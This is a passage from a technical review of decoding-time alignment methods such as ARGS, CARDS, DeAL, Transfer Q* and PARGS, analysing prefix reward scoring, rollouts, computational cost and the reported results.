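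The method's best-known example, a prompt about hacking a bank account, is an easy case because the first sentence of a refusal contains most of what matters for its score. The 85.5% reduction in tokens with an ideal cutoff also comes from this one prompt. Sun and colleagues expect the correlation between partial and final scores to vary between prompts, and suggest discarding more responses where it is high. The method they tested discards the same fraction for every prompt.

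A batch can also contain both finished and unfinished responses. If the reward model underrates unfinished text in general, short replies will be kept over longer, better ones. The same bias can make ARGS stop too early.

### Scoring at natural boundaries

A different way to ask less of the reward model is to choose where it has to give a score. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, proposed a method called CARDS that scores text only where a unit of meaning seems to end. To find these places, CARDS uses the entropy of the language model's next-token distribution:

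H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

The entropy of a language model's next-token distribution is low when one token is nearly certain and high when many are plausible. It is usually fairly low within a phrase and higher at the start of the next one. CARDS therefore ends a segment when the entropy for the next token reaches a threshold, which was 3.0 for LLaMA-7B and 2.0 for Mistral-7B. An entropy of 3.0, measured with natural logarithms, is equivalent to an even choice between about 20 tokens. Most segments were shorter than 20 tokens, and CARDS cuts off any that reach a limit such as 32 tokens.

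The reward model then scores the prompt and the text up to the end of the new segment. CARDS compares this score with a threshold that rises towards a target as the response gets longer, because longer prefixes tend to score higher. It always accepts the segment if the score reaches the threshold. If the score falls short by d points, CARDS accepts the segment with probability e^(−d/0.7), which is 24% for one point and 6% for two. If CARDS rejects the segment, the language model writes another version.

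This procedure would sample from the target distribution π* if the score at the end of each segment equaled the soft value there and the threshold were high enough. Li and colleagues argue that their assumption is weaker than the one behind ARGS, since the reward model has to be accurate only at the ends of segments. They are right, but training on complete responses doesn't determine the score of a prefix, whether it ends at a segment boundary or partway through a segment.

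Unlike ARGS and Speculative Rejection, CARDS also needs scores to be comparable across prompts. The other two methods compare candidates for the same prompt, so the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores cancels out. CARDS uses the same target score for every prompt, 8.5 in the LLaMA-7B experiments, so it could repeatedly reject good segments for a prompt whose scores all run low.

To test their assumption, Li and colleagues plotted the reward model's accuracy for segments of different lengths. Accuracy was closest to that on full responses when they used ordinary reward scores at high-entropy cuts. The alternatives were self-reward, in which the language model rates its own text, and a weighted implicit reward, which comes from the token probabilities of a tuned model. The plots don't include exact numbers, so it is hard to judge how large the advantage is. In another comparison, prefixes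 of rejected responses scored much lower when cut at high entropy than when cut at fixed lengths. But we can infer little about ranking from this without the matching scores for preferred responses.

Ending segments at full stops, a simpler rule, worked at least as well. When Li and colleagues tried it, GPT-4's average rating of the replies rose from 7.66 to 7.80 out of 10, and the guiding reward model's score rose too, but the method generated 55% more tokens. This supports scoring at natural boundaries and suggests that the entropy rule mainly saves computation.

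### Better text or only higher scores?

The replies from CARDS scored well with the reward model that guided them. Li and colleagues also scored them with a second reward model, which is a more demanding check:

| Language model | Method | Guiding reward model | Second reward model | GPT-4 rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | No steering | 5.80 | 1.58 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA-7B | ARGS | 7.85 | 2.94 | 5.82 |
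| LLaMA-7B | CARDS | 8.30 | 3.89 | 6.28 |
| Mistral-7B | No steering | 5.05 | 6.05 | 7.05 |
| Mistral-7B | ARGS | 8.85 | 2.05 | 7.57 |
| Mistral-7B | CARDS | 12.49 | 6.14 | 7.65 |

With LLaMA-7B, CARDS comes first on all three measures. With Mistral-7B, it raises the guiding reward model's score by 7.4 points but the second reward model's score by only 0.1, so most of the gain seems specific to the guiding model. ARGS raises the guiding model's score by only 3.8 points and lowers the second model's by 4.0. But GPT-4 rated the ARGS replies above the unsteered ones, so the second reward model may have biases of its own.

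CARDS was also much faster than best-of-20 in these tests, taking 76 minutes instead of 235 to produce 100 replies with LLaMA-7B. This threefold difference is a fair measure of the computation saved, but not of the waiting time. Both methods needed about 0.05 seconds per model call, which suggests that best-of-20 generated its 20 replies one after another. It would finish far sooner if a GPU generated them in parallel. CARDS is harder to run in parallel because different responses reach the ends of their segments at different times. When Li and colleagues processed four prompts together with shared cut points, the score that the guiding model gave the responses fell from 12.17 to 9.74.

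CARDS falls between discarding and steering. It makes perhaps five to ten decisions per response, compared with 128 for ARGS, and it compares longer pieces of text. But each accepted segment is final, and CARDS never compares complete responses.

### Fixed blocks and a mislabelled scorer

AdaSearch, the method of Quamar and colleagues, selects text in fixed-length blocks instead of at natural boundaries, with four blocks of 32 tokens in a 128-token reply. Its main innovation is to use more of the token budget on the opening. One schedule tries 64 candidates for the first block, then 32, 16 and 8 for the others. These 120 candidate blocks contain 3,840 tokens, the same number that best-of-30 generates.

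Quamar and colleagues argue that fixed blocks are good enough because they use process reward models. Their list of scorers doesn't bear this out:

- For harmlessness, they used the same DeBERTa preference model as in their correlation tests.
- For positive film reviews, they used a DistilBERT classifier that learned sentiment from the Rotten Tomatoes dataset.
- For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, the only process reward model of the three.

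The mislabelling makes the harmlessness results more interesting, because they show what an ordinary reward model can do with fixed blocks. GPT-4.1 compared each method's replies with unsteered ones on 300 prompts from each dataset. The averages over eight language models were:

| Method | HH-RLHF | HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-30 | 70.5% | 79.1% |
| Blocks, most candidates at the end | 72.5% | 83.3% |
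| Blocks, equal numbers | 75.4% | 86.3% |
| Blocks, most candidates at the start | 76.9% | 87.5% |

Choosing block by block, with the same number of candidates for each block, accounts for most of the improvement over best-of-30. The front-loaded schedule adds between one and two points. It uses the most candidates for the first 32 tokens, where the scores predict the final reward least well. This can still help because candidates differ most in that block, and selection improves the result more when a rough score is used on very different candidates than when an accurate score is used on nearly identical ones.

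However, the test favours early selection, because the judge was told to consider only how harmless and non-toxic each reply was, and a model often decides whether to refuse in its first sentence. The results don't show whether the replies were also more helpful. The sentiment experiments are similarly favourable, because an unfinished review resembles the single sentences in Rotten Tomatoes, and a review that opens warmly tends to stay warm. The mathematics results come from a scorer whose training included intermediate steps, and Quamar and colleagues doubled the block length there because 32-token blocks often cut a step in half.

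### Stopping reasoning early

Recent work on early stopping mostly covers mathematics and coding, where a test can show whether the final answer is right. The main studies from 2025 and 2026 don't test an ordinary preference reward model on unfinished text, so they provide only indirect evidence on this question.

*Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) came closest. It applied process reward models, which normally score a solution at the end of each reasoning step, partway through a step. These models were trained on partial solutions but not on partial steps. Dropping three quarters of the candidates after 32 to 128 tokens of each step cut computation by a factor of 1.4 to 9 without lowering accuracy.

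The paper reports correlations above 0.9 between "partial" and "final" rewards after 64 tokens, but "final" here means the end of the current step. Predicting the score a few dozen tokens ahead is much easier than predicting whether the whole solution will be right.

Cheshmi and colleagues also give an upper limit on the chance of dropping the best of N candidates:

(N − 1) · exp(−Δ² / 4σ²)

Here Δ is the smallest gap in expected partial score between the best candidate and any other, and σ measures the noise. With 64 candidates, the limit guarantees a risk below 5% only when Δ exceeds 5.3σ. The gap between candidates from the same model will often be smaller than that, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the formula is.

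### Stopping coding agents early

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs tests to fix a reported bug. A run can take hundreds of thousands of tokens, so stopping a hopeless run early would save many tokens.

*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma et al., 2026) trained small monitors on unfinished runs. Each training example showed the agent's three most recent actions and was labeled according to the run's eventual result. A monitor's AUC is the probability that it rates a random failed run as more likely to fail than a random successful one. At the agent's fifth step, the AUC was 0.642, compared with 0.494, about chance, for the same language model without this training. On one benchmark, the monitor kept 99% of the successful runs but stopped only 5% of the failures, cutting the cost per solved task by 4.5%. On a more expensive benchmark, the saving was 24%, but the monitor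 also stopped more than a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded.

An AUC of this kind can come from recognising hard tasks instead of bad attempts. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, separated these two effects using 147,002 runs, with repeated attempts at many of the same tasks. Their monitors were also trained on unfinished runs. After 20,000 tokens, the monitors could predict to some extent which tasks an agent would solve, but their AUC for comparing two attempts at the same task was about 0.50, which is chance level.

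Speculative Rejection needs this second ability, telling better attempts at a task from worse ones, because all its candidates answer the same prompt. Liang and colleagues tested one run per task for each agent, so their AUC can't show whether their monitor has this ability. Stopping work on hard tasks can still save money, but it doesn't help choose between attempts.

Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, had more success with a language model as judge. Without any training of its weights on partial work, the judge wrote a list of criteria for each task, using lessons from earlier runs with known results, and scored several unfinished runs side by side. For one agent, choosing at random among eight candidates per task solved 58.6% of tasks. The judge raised this to 64.8% after seeing the first 20 turns and 67.6% after 60. Some of the gain may come from the search,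 which spends further effort on promising runs, rather than from the scores.

Two trained scorers did worse in the same test. SWE-RM, which was trained on complete runs and scored only complete runs, reached 61.6%. OpenHands Critic was trained on intermediate states but reached only 57.8% after 20 turns, slightly below random choice. Yao and colleagues suspect that it performs poorly on agents unlike those in its training data. Training on partial work evidently doesn't guarantee useful early scores for a different model. A judge also doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. In a separate experiment, Yao and colleagues' judge ranked unfinished runs in an order that matched the final results in only 61% of pairs.

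How much harm a wrong decision does also depends on what replaces the discarded work. If an agent has a budget of 75,000 tokens and a monitor stops it after 20,000, a fresh attempt has only 55,000 left. Srinivasan and colleagues found that letting the run continue solved more tasks at lower average cost in 216 of the 224 settings they tried. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026), whose monitor was trained on unfinished runs, reduces this loss by passing the stopped run's edits to the next attempt. With one agent, keeping the edits raised the share of solved tasks from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting from nothing gave 66.8%.

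Speculative Rejection avoids the problem because it generates its candidates in parallel. When it wrongly drops a response, the remaining unfinished responses are just as far along, so it doesn't have to restart generation.

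## Does completing the response before scoring it solve the problem?

Speculative Rejection, CARDS and AdaSearch limit the damage from bad prefix scores but still use them. A decoder can avoid prefix scores by finishing the text first. For each candidate token, it generates a rollout to the end of the response and gives the candidate the reward model's score for the finished text. It then appends the winning token, discards the rollouts and repeats this at the next position.

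Completing the response first means that the reward model scores only the kind of text it was trained on. For example, "Many people think it is Sydney" gets the score of "Many people think it is Sydney, but it is Canberra" if the language model continues it that way. This also fixes two other problems with ARGS. The end-of-sequence token is no longer compared with unfinished text, because every candidate leads to a finished response. The scale is also correct, because a one-point gap between two candidates is a one-point gap between two final rewards.

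A rollout is only one of many ways a response could continue, and generating it takes far more computation than scoring a prefix. The two best-known methods of this kind, DeAL and Transfer Q*, both limit the number of rollouts, and DeAL also limits their length.

### DeAL looks a few dozen tokens ahead

Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), in *DeAL*, start from the observation that many goals can't be checked halfway. Nobody can tell whether a sentence will stay within ten words until it ends. Their method scores each candidate v as

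c(v) = log π_ref([y, v] | x) + λ · r(x, [y, v, continuation])

The first term covers the whole text so far, but the candidates differ only in v, so this term ranks them just as the log-probability in ARGS does. The weight λ corresponds to w in ARGS. Unlike ARGS, this method adds a continuation, which the language model writes greedily, up to a fixed number of tokens.

Two of the tests used rules that a program can check, with a lookahead of 32 tokens. In the first, models had to write a sentence containing three to five given keywords. DeAL raised the share of complete successes from 62% to 80% with Falcon-7B, from 71% to 85% with MPT-7B, and from 30% to 51% with Dolly-v2-3B. In the second, models had to summarise a news article in at most ten words, and DeAL raised compliance from 16% to 73% with Falcon and from 3% to 53% with MPT. In both tasks 32 tokens usually reach the end of the text,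 so these results are good evidence of what nearly complete rollouts can do.

The summaries also show a limit of lookahead, which can only choose among the continuations that the language model offers. When the prompt didn't mention the ten-word rule, DeAL still got Falcon to obey it 44% of the time, but only 48% of the summaries were factually faithful, compared with 79% with the rule in the prompt and no DeAL. Huang and colleagues found that without the rule in the prompt, the five candidate tokens at each step rarely led to a good short summary.

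For harmlessness and helpfulness, they trained three small reward models on different parts of HH-RLHF and used them to steer MPT-7B. Human annotators labelled the replies:

| Method | Harmless, HarmfulQ | Harmless, HH-RLHF | Helpful, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43% | 40% | 33% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 63% | 43% | 60% |
| Beam search, best finished reply by harmlessness | 40% | 47% | 53% |
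| DeAL, harmlessness reward | 100% | 57% | 23% |
| DeAL, helpfulness reward | 20% | 37% | 77% |
| DeAL, joint reward | 100% | 67% | 67% |

Every figure is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests that each test used about 30 prompts. The rise from 43% to 100% is far too large to be luck, but the seven-point lead over safety instructions in the last column comes from only two replies and could be luck.

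In a further test, the reply to each harmful question began with "To do that,". These words are innocuous, so any harm comes from the continuation. The share of harmless replies was 17% without steering, 20% with safety instructions, and 73% with DeAL.

Huang and colleagues compared DeAL with prompting, reranked beam search and reinforcement learning, but not with ARGS. None of the three methods they tested against scores the bare prefix at every token, as ARGS does, so the results can't show how much of the gain comes from the lookahead and how much from steering at every token. The published replies are also mostly one sentence long. A lookahead of 32 tokens would finish many of them, but it would leave a reply of several paragraphs about as unfinished as before.

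### Transfer Q* borrows a better writer

In theory, Transfer Q* scores a candidate by the average reward of the responses produced when a model already fine-tuned, usually with DPO, completes it. The published algorithm instead samples one continuation for each of ten candidates and uses the reward of that single completed response. In an appendix, Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis concerns exact averages while the implementation relies on samples.

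The fine-tuned model also supplies the token probabilities. The method multiplies each candidate's probability under that model by e raised to the rollout's reward, so it adds more steering to a model already fine-tuned for reward. In the earlier two-token example, where A leads to a reward of 3 or 0 and B always to 1, a model that samples exactly from π* picks A 64% of the time. Applying the Transfer Q* rule to this model, even with exact averages, raises that to 89%. This may suit someone who wants more reward than the fine-tuned model delivers, but it overshoots π*, which the model would have matched without the rule.

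GPT-4 compared Transfer Q* with other methods on 300 prompts per dataset. The figures are the percentage of prompts on which Transfer Q* won or tied:

| Opponent | UltraFeedback | HH-RLHF | Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS on the reference model | 86.7% | 72.0% | 75.3% |
| ARGS on the DPO model | 68.0% | 71.3% | 74.0% |
| DPO model without steering | 70.7% | 77.3% | 70.0% |
| Approximate version of controlled decoding | 66.7% | 65.3% | 67.3% |

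The second row gives the fair comparison with ARGS, because both methods there start from the fine-tuned model. Ties count as wins for Transfer Q*, but with its score of 68.0% on UltraFeedback, 36% of the comparisons would have to be ties for the two methods to have won equally often, which is unlikely. So Transfer Q* did better than ARGS in these tests, but it used far more computation, and the table doesn't show what ARGS or best-of-N could have achieved with the same amount.

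The reward figures are harder to use because Chakraborty and colleagues rescale them so that the reference model scores 0 and Transfer Q* scores 1 on every dataset. Their headline improvement of "up to 1.45x" over controlled decoding may therefore mean a gain over the reference model that is up to 45% larger, which could be a large or small difference in the original reward.

A second version handles the case where the available model was fine-tuned for a different reward. It multiplies the rollout's reward by a weight, which is the continuation's probability under the desired model divided by its probability under the available model. These weights average 1, so the arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores would still cancel out with many rollouts per candidate, but it doesn't with only one. For example, if two candidates have weights of 0.5 and 2, adding 10 to every reward adds 5 to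 one score and 20 to the other. Even so, this version earned more reward than the unweighted one when Chakraborty and colleagues artificially altered the reward model.

### The same methods in other hands

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *GenARM*, ran ARGS and Transfer Q* while testing their own method. They used 300 HH-RLHF prompts, replies of up to 128 tokens, and the ARGS developers' published reward model. To save time, they had Transfer Q* add only 20 tokens to each candidate, so the reward model was usually still scoring unfinished text.

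GPT-4 judged each method's responses against a DPO model's. With a tie counted as half a win, ARGS scored 26.9% and Transfer Q* scored 33.7%. Against GenARM, the new method, they did about equally badly, at 30.6% and 30.8%. A gap of about seven points in one comparison and almost none in the other is weak evidence that Transfer Q*'s 20-token lookahead helps. Transfer Q* was also much slower, taking 130.5 seconds to write 128 tokens on one GPU, compared with 7.7 seconds for ARGS.

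These results conflict with the original ones, in which Transfer Q* won or tied against a DPO model at least 70% of the time. The difference could be due to the short lookahead or to the choice of model used to continue the candidates, which Xu and colleagues don't specify. If they used the reference model, they tested something closer to DeAL with sampled continuations than to Transfer Q* as designed.

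### What a single rollout measures

The two-token example shows what can go wrong even when every rollout is complete and the reward model makes no mistakes. The reference model writes the continuations, so A succeeds one time in five, and the decoder takes whichever candidate scores higher:

| How the decoder scores A and B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|
| One greedy rollout each | 0% |
| One sampled rollout each | 20% |
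| Eight sampled rollouts each, mean reward | 20% |
| Eight sampled rollouts each, estimated soft value | 83% |
| Exact soft values | 100% |

With one sampled rollout each, A usually loses even though it has the higher soft value. More rollouts help only if the decoder uses them to estimate the soft value, because a single success among the eight rollouts then puts A ahead. If the decoder uses the plain mean instead, it will almost never choose A once it has enough rollouts.

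Sampling the token instead of taking the top score doesn't fix the problem with using a single rollout. If both tokens start out equally probable and β = 1, the decoder chooses A with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two rollouts. Averaged over the possible rollouts, this is 39%, which is the Bradley-Terry probability that people would prefer A's completion to B's. So with one rollout per candidate, a method designed around the mean final reward follows a different target.

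With ten candidates, the decoder can also pick a token only because its rollout was lucky. Suppose all ten tokens are equally good and final rewards have a standard deviation of 2. The best of the ten rollouts will then score about 3 points above average by luck. The decoder picks the token that began that rollout, but it discards the rest of the rollout and writes a new continuation, losing the 3-point gain that best-of-10 would have kept.

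Greedy rollouts remove this luck, because the same candidate always gets the same continuation. If they run to the end and the decoder always takes the candidate with the highest final reward, the finished response scores at least as high as the one from ordinary greedy decoding. The best score can't fall from one position to the next, because the most probable token continues the chosen rollout and so keeps its score available. This guarantee doesn't apply to DeAL, which cuts the lookahead short and also counts log-probability. Greedy rollouts also never reach A's good ending, because the most probable continuation of A is a failure. A decoder that kept steering after A could have found it.

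The scores also depend on which model writes the rollouts. If a model other than the decoder continues a candidate's argument badly, the candidate can lose even though the decoder would have finished it well.

### Mistakes about finished text

Completing the response before scoring it does not correct the reward model's errors on complete responses, and it creates many more opportunities for those errors to affect what the decoder chooses. With ten candidates at each of 128 positions, the reward model scores 1,280 completed responses to produce one reply.

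An accurate reward model can also serve users badly if it measures only one of the qualities they need. In the DeAL tests, the search worked in both of these cases, but steering by harmlessness alone cut helpful replies from 33% to 23%, and steering by helpfulness alone cut harmless replies to HarmfulQ from 43% to 20%.

In one published example from Transfer Q*, the task is to find the next number in the sequence 2, 6, 14, 30, 62. Each term is twice the previous one plus two, so the answer is 126. Transfer Q* produced a confident explanation that each term is three times the one before, which fails at the third number. ARGS and the approximate version of controlled decoding also got it wrong. Scoring finished text can't help if the reward model overrates a fluent wrong answer or if none of the rollouts contain the right one, and either may have happened here.

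### 635 times the tokens

Suppose a decoder completes all ten candidates at every position of a 128-token response. After the first token each rollout needs 127 more tokens, after the second 126, and so on down to zero. The rollouts total 8,128 tokens per candidate slot and 81,280 across all ten, which is 635 times the length of the response. For k candidates and T tokens the factor is k(T − 1)/2, so it grows with the length of the response and reaches almost 5,000 for ten candidates and 1,000 tokens.

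Using eight rollouts per candidate, as in the table above, would multiply all of this by eight.

Running the ten candidates in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. The positions must still be processed one after another, which takes 8,256 steps instead of 128. Xu and colleagues' 20-token version took 130.5 seconds for 2,688 steps, or just under 0.05 seconds per step. At that speed, full completion would take nearly seven minutes for a reply of perhaps 90 words.

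The same number of tokens would be enough for best-of-635. That method needs half as many reward-model scorings, can generate all its responses at once, and returns a response that the reward model has scored. If rewards follow a bell curve, the best of 635 responses is about 3.1 standard deviations above the average. Best-of-635 also can't stray very far from the reference model. It makes no response more than 635 times as probable as before, so the KL divergence is at most log 635, or about 6.5. The bound that Chakraborty and colleagues prove for Transfer Q* grows with the length of the response. With their setting and rewards between 0 and 1, it exceeds 128 for a response of 128 tokens. The real divergence may be small, but this bound doesn't guarantee it.

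Rollouts at every token could still beat best-of-635 in principle, because once a decoder has a good opening, it spends the remaining compute on continuations of that opening, while best-of-N starts each response from scratch. But neither the DeAL nor the Transfer Q* experiments compare the two approaches at equal compute. The opening figure of the Transfer Q* paper labels best-of-N the "Oracle" and presents the new method as narrowing the gap to it.

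The decoder could easily do better without extra compute. By the end, it has generated and scored more than a thousand finished responses, and it could return the best of them whenever that one scores higher than the response it assembled token by token.

### Making rollouts cheaper

Choosing less often saves the most tokens. Suppose the decoder generates ten complete responses, keeps the first 32 tokens of the best one, generates ten new completions from there, and repeats this at 64 and 96 tokens. The reward model scores only complete responses, and the decoder generates 3,200 tokens in total, the same as best-of-25. The first round is itself best-of-10, so a decoder that stores the best response it has found can't end up with a lower reward than best-of-10.

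Another option is to look ahead only when the language model is uncertain about the next token. *AdaDec* (2025) does this for code generation, extending several candidate tokens greedily and comparing the results. It ranks the candidates by the language model's own average log-probability rather than a reward model's score, but the same approach would also apply to reward models. If one position in ten, spread evenly through the reply, needed rollouts, the factor of 635 would fall to about 64.

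Researchers have also made the rollouts faster. Huang and colleagues suggest letting a smaller model write the lookahead, but this changes the continuation policy, so a candidate may be marked down for the smaller model's failures. Speculative decoding also uses a small model, but only to propose several tokens at a time, which the large model checks in a single pass. *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025) notes that speculative sampling reproduces the large model's distribution exactly, so the rollouts get faster and their expected scores stay the same.

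*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the same problem in training, explains that the gain from speculative decoding depends on how many proposed tokens the large model accepts and how much computation the proposals take. In one system it covers, drafting from short repeated word sequences was slower than ordinary decoding. *Constrained Decoding with Speculative Lookaheads* (Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues, 2025) applies speculation to lookahead decoding, which it describes as little used in practice because it takes so much computation, and reports a significant gain in efficiency. Even with a threefold speedup, completing the response at every token would take about 210 times as long as plain decoding.

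Other savings are smaller or apply to a different part of the computation. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* reuses the language model's stored results so that the model doesn't reprocess earlier text at each step, but the model still has to generate every new token. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* combines drafts from a small model with reward-weighted selection and cuts waiting time by up to 28%.

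Zhang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward*, reduce the computation enough to stream text as the user reads. Their decoder builds a small tree of continuations, two branches at a time in steps of ten tokens, and looks two steps ahead. When it commits to a branch, it reuses the tokens it has already generated beyond that point. With these settings, it generates about four tokens for each one in the final text, instead of several hundred.

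It does this without completing the response. The text is still unfinished after two steps, so Zhang and colleagues add a reward channel to the language model and train that channel to predict the final reward at every token. With the language model frozen, the method beat greedy decoding in 79.7% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win, although the judge was the same reward model that had labelled the training data. Looking further ahead improved the results, but considering more branches sometimes made them worse, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to noise in the predicted rewards.

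## What changes when the reward model is trained on prefixes of preferred and rejected responses?

Rollouts let the reward model score finished text, but the decoder has to generate new ones for every reply. A developer can instead retrain the reward model once on prefixes. Each score then takes a single pass, as it does in ARGS. Retraining took about two hours on four GPUs for the small reward model that Rashid and colleagues used to steer summaries.

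The simplest way to train a reward model on prefixes needs no new annotation. The developer takes two responses that people have already compared, cuts both after the same number of tokens, and labels the prefix of the preferred response as preferred. Cutting the same two responses at other lengths produces more training pairs from one comparison, and the developer trains the model on all of them with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

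### A label that comes from the ending

Suppose annotators preferred "Many people think it is Sydney, but it is Canberra" to "The capital of Australia is Melbourne". If both responses are cut after three words, the reward model is trained to score "Many people think" above "The capital of". Nobody judged these fragments, and neither is better written than the other. Rashid and colleagues concede that annotators would find such fragments hard to compare.

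But the inherited label can still be useful, because it records which prefix led to the preferred response. Much like the score of a single rollout, it is one sample of how well the prefix tends to turn out. In other pairs, "The capital of" will continue with "Australia is Canberra" and win. Over enough data, the wins and losses of similar prefixes should average out. When two responses start with the same words, the pair provides no training signal until they diverge.

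Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, measured how often an inherited label stays correct. They study methods such as DPO, which train the language model directly on preference pairs, and they cut the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one. They then had a language model complete the cut response and used the reward model ArmoRM to check whether the ranking had changed. It stayed the same in 91.4%, 93.8% and 98.5% of pairs in three settings. These prefixes are long, because one response in every pair stays whole, so labels may not hold up as well when responses are cut after only five tokens.

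In a further experiment with shorter prefixes, Xiao and colleagues truncated 1,000 pairs of UltraFeedback responses at various lengths and scored completions of both sides. The preferred side's average advantage appeared early and then grew by less and less, so even a short prefix carries some of the preference signal on average.

It is less clear how consistent the labels need to be. In three experiments with Llama-3-8B, training on the cut pairs lowered the win rate on an instruction-following benchmark by 2.8 points where 93.8% of rankings still held after cutting, and raised it by 2.0 and 2.9 points where 98.5% and 98.9% did. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the method depends on consistent labels. Yet their largest gain, 11.8 points, came from a Mistral model where only 91.4% did. Some of that gain probably came from removing the difference in length between responses rather than from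 training on prefixes, because cutting each response to the same percentage of its own length helped far less than cutting both to the same number of tokens.

*Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) trains reward models on prefixes with inherited labels, using the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. Accuracy was 79% when training on full responses, 80% on the first half of each response, and 76% on the first quarter. These results support inherited labels less strongly than they appear to, because a quarter of a long response is longer than a quarter of a short one, so the reward model still has information about which response was longer.

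Preference labels from complete responses should be most reliable for prefixes when the early text determines which response is better. For example, a refusal usually differs from a compliant answer in its first few words, and Xiao and colleagues' method raised the share of safe replies to harmful requests from 45.2% to 82.1% with the Mistral model. They warn that the method may not suit mathematics, where the final answer can determine which response is better.

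### What the retrained score means

Rashid and colleagues call their version PARGS, for Partial Alignment as Reward-Guided Sampling. It has one loss for each prefix length i:

L_i = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w¹…y_wⁱ) − r(x, y_l¹…y_lⁱ))]

Here y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the rejected one, and E averages over the pairs in the dataset. If one response ends before the other, padding fills the gap. Using every prefix length would take a lot of compute, so training uses a random subset of prefixes, with twice as many prefixes as full examples for summarization and one and a half times as many for the other tasks.

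Their Lemma 2 describes what this training produces, given unlimited data and a sufficiently expressive reward model. For a prefix p of one response and a prefix q of another,

σ(r(x, p) − r(x, q)) = the probability that the response beginning with p is preferred to the one beginning with q

This is the last of the four targets in the two-token example, and it improves on a score that the loss does not constrain. But the loss cannot guarantee everything the lemma states, for two reasons.

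One is that a mixture of Bradley-Terry preferences generally isn't a Bradley-Terry preference. Suppose token A leads to a reward of 3 one time in five and otherwise to 0, token B always leads to 1, and a new token C always leads to 2. A's completion is preferred to B's 39% of the time, and B's is preferred to C's 27% of the time. Scores that match both figures put A 1.44 points below C, which predicts that A's completion is preferred to C's 19% of the time, but the true figure is 24%. The circular preferences described earlier are a more extreme case of the same problem.

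Even a sufficiently expressive model cannot bring the mismatch to zero, contrary to the claim in the proof. A bigger network can give any prefix any score, but it still gives each prefix only one, and no set of single scores fits all three comparisons. The trained scores are a compromise that depends on which prefixes the dataset compares. The error may well be small in practice. It is five percentage points in this example, and it shrinks when the completions of a prefix earn similar rewards.

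The other reason is that the lemma allows p and q to have different lengths, while the loss compares only prefixes of equal length. Adding 5 to the score of every 20-token prefix changes no comparison between two 20-token prefixes. Padding supplies some of the missing information, because a response that ended after 30 tokens is still compared with the 80-token prefix of its rival, which links the scores of finished and unfinished texts. But the loss never directly compares two unfinished texts of different lengths.

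PARGS compares candidates of the same length at each step, so it doesn't need scores that are comparable across lengths. A method like CARDS does, because it checks segments against a threshold that changes with length.

### Two policies in one decoder

PARGS adds the retrained score to the log-probability just as ARGS does, then samples the next token instead of taking the best one. Theorem 3 relates the result to the penalised objective. For each length i, define a policy that treats the prefix score as though it were the final reward:

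π_i(p | x) = π_ref(p | x) · exp(β · r(x, p)) / Z_i(x), for every prefix p of i tokens

The theorem states that PARGS picks token i with a probability proportional to

π_i([p, v] | x) / π_{i−1}(p | x)

where p is the text so far and v is the candidate. If π_i and π_{i−1} were views of a single policy, this ratio would simply be that policy's next-token probability. They generally aren't. Summing π_i over all possible last tokens should give back π_{i−1}, and it does so only if exp(β · r) for each prefix is proportional to the average of exp(β · r) over its one-token extensions. That is the backward rule for soft values. So Theorem 3 amounts to saying that scores trained in this way aren't soft values.

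In the two-token example, with β = 1 and scores that match the chance of being preferred, π_1 picks A 39% of the time, while the policy for finished responses starts with A 64% of the time. PARGS therefore picks A too rarely. Once it has picked A, it reaches the good ending 83% of the time, which is the correct rate, because the last token completes the response and the score is then the reward. The objective is 1.20 with PARGS, much closer to the 1.33 for exact soft values than to the 0.80 without steering.

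The user receives a finished response, and only the policy for finished responses is based on all of it, so it is hard to agree with Rashid and colleagues that none of the policies for different lengths is necessarily better than the others. Their better argument is that sampling exactly from the policy for finished responses requires a sum over every possible continuation, so any fast method can only approximate it.

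The theorem also gives no reason to prefer PARGS to ARGS. Its proof doesn't depend on how the reward model was trained, so it holds for any function that assigns a number to a prefix, including a reward model trained on complete responses. The case for PARGS depends on what its scores mean and how well they work.

### PARGS against ARGS

The experiments used GPT2-large for Reddit summaries (the TL;DR dataset), Llama-2-7B for HH-RLHF dialogue, and Zephyr-7B for UltraFeedback. A reward model trained on full responses scored 100 outputs per method:

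| Task | ARGS | PARGS, greedy | PARGS, sampled | Best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 1.57 ± 0.21 | 2.06 ± 0.20 | 2.36 ± 0.20 | 2.20 ± 0.19 |
| HH-RLHF | −0.97 ± 0.19 | −0.97 ± 0.18 | −0.88 ± 0.19 | 0.17 ± 0.18 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.01 ± 0.12 | 0.21 ± 0.12 | 0.21 ± 0.09 | 1.15 ± 0.08 |

The figures after ± are standard errors. PARGS improves on ARGS by a large margin on summaries, but there is almost no gain on dialogue. On summaries, sampled PARGS comes close to reinforcement learning, which scored 2.41. A test comparing the methods prompt by prompt gave p-values of about 0.000005 for summaries, 0.04 for UltraFeedback and 0.46 for dialogue.

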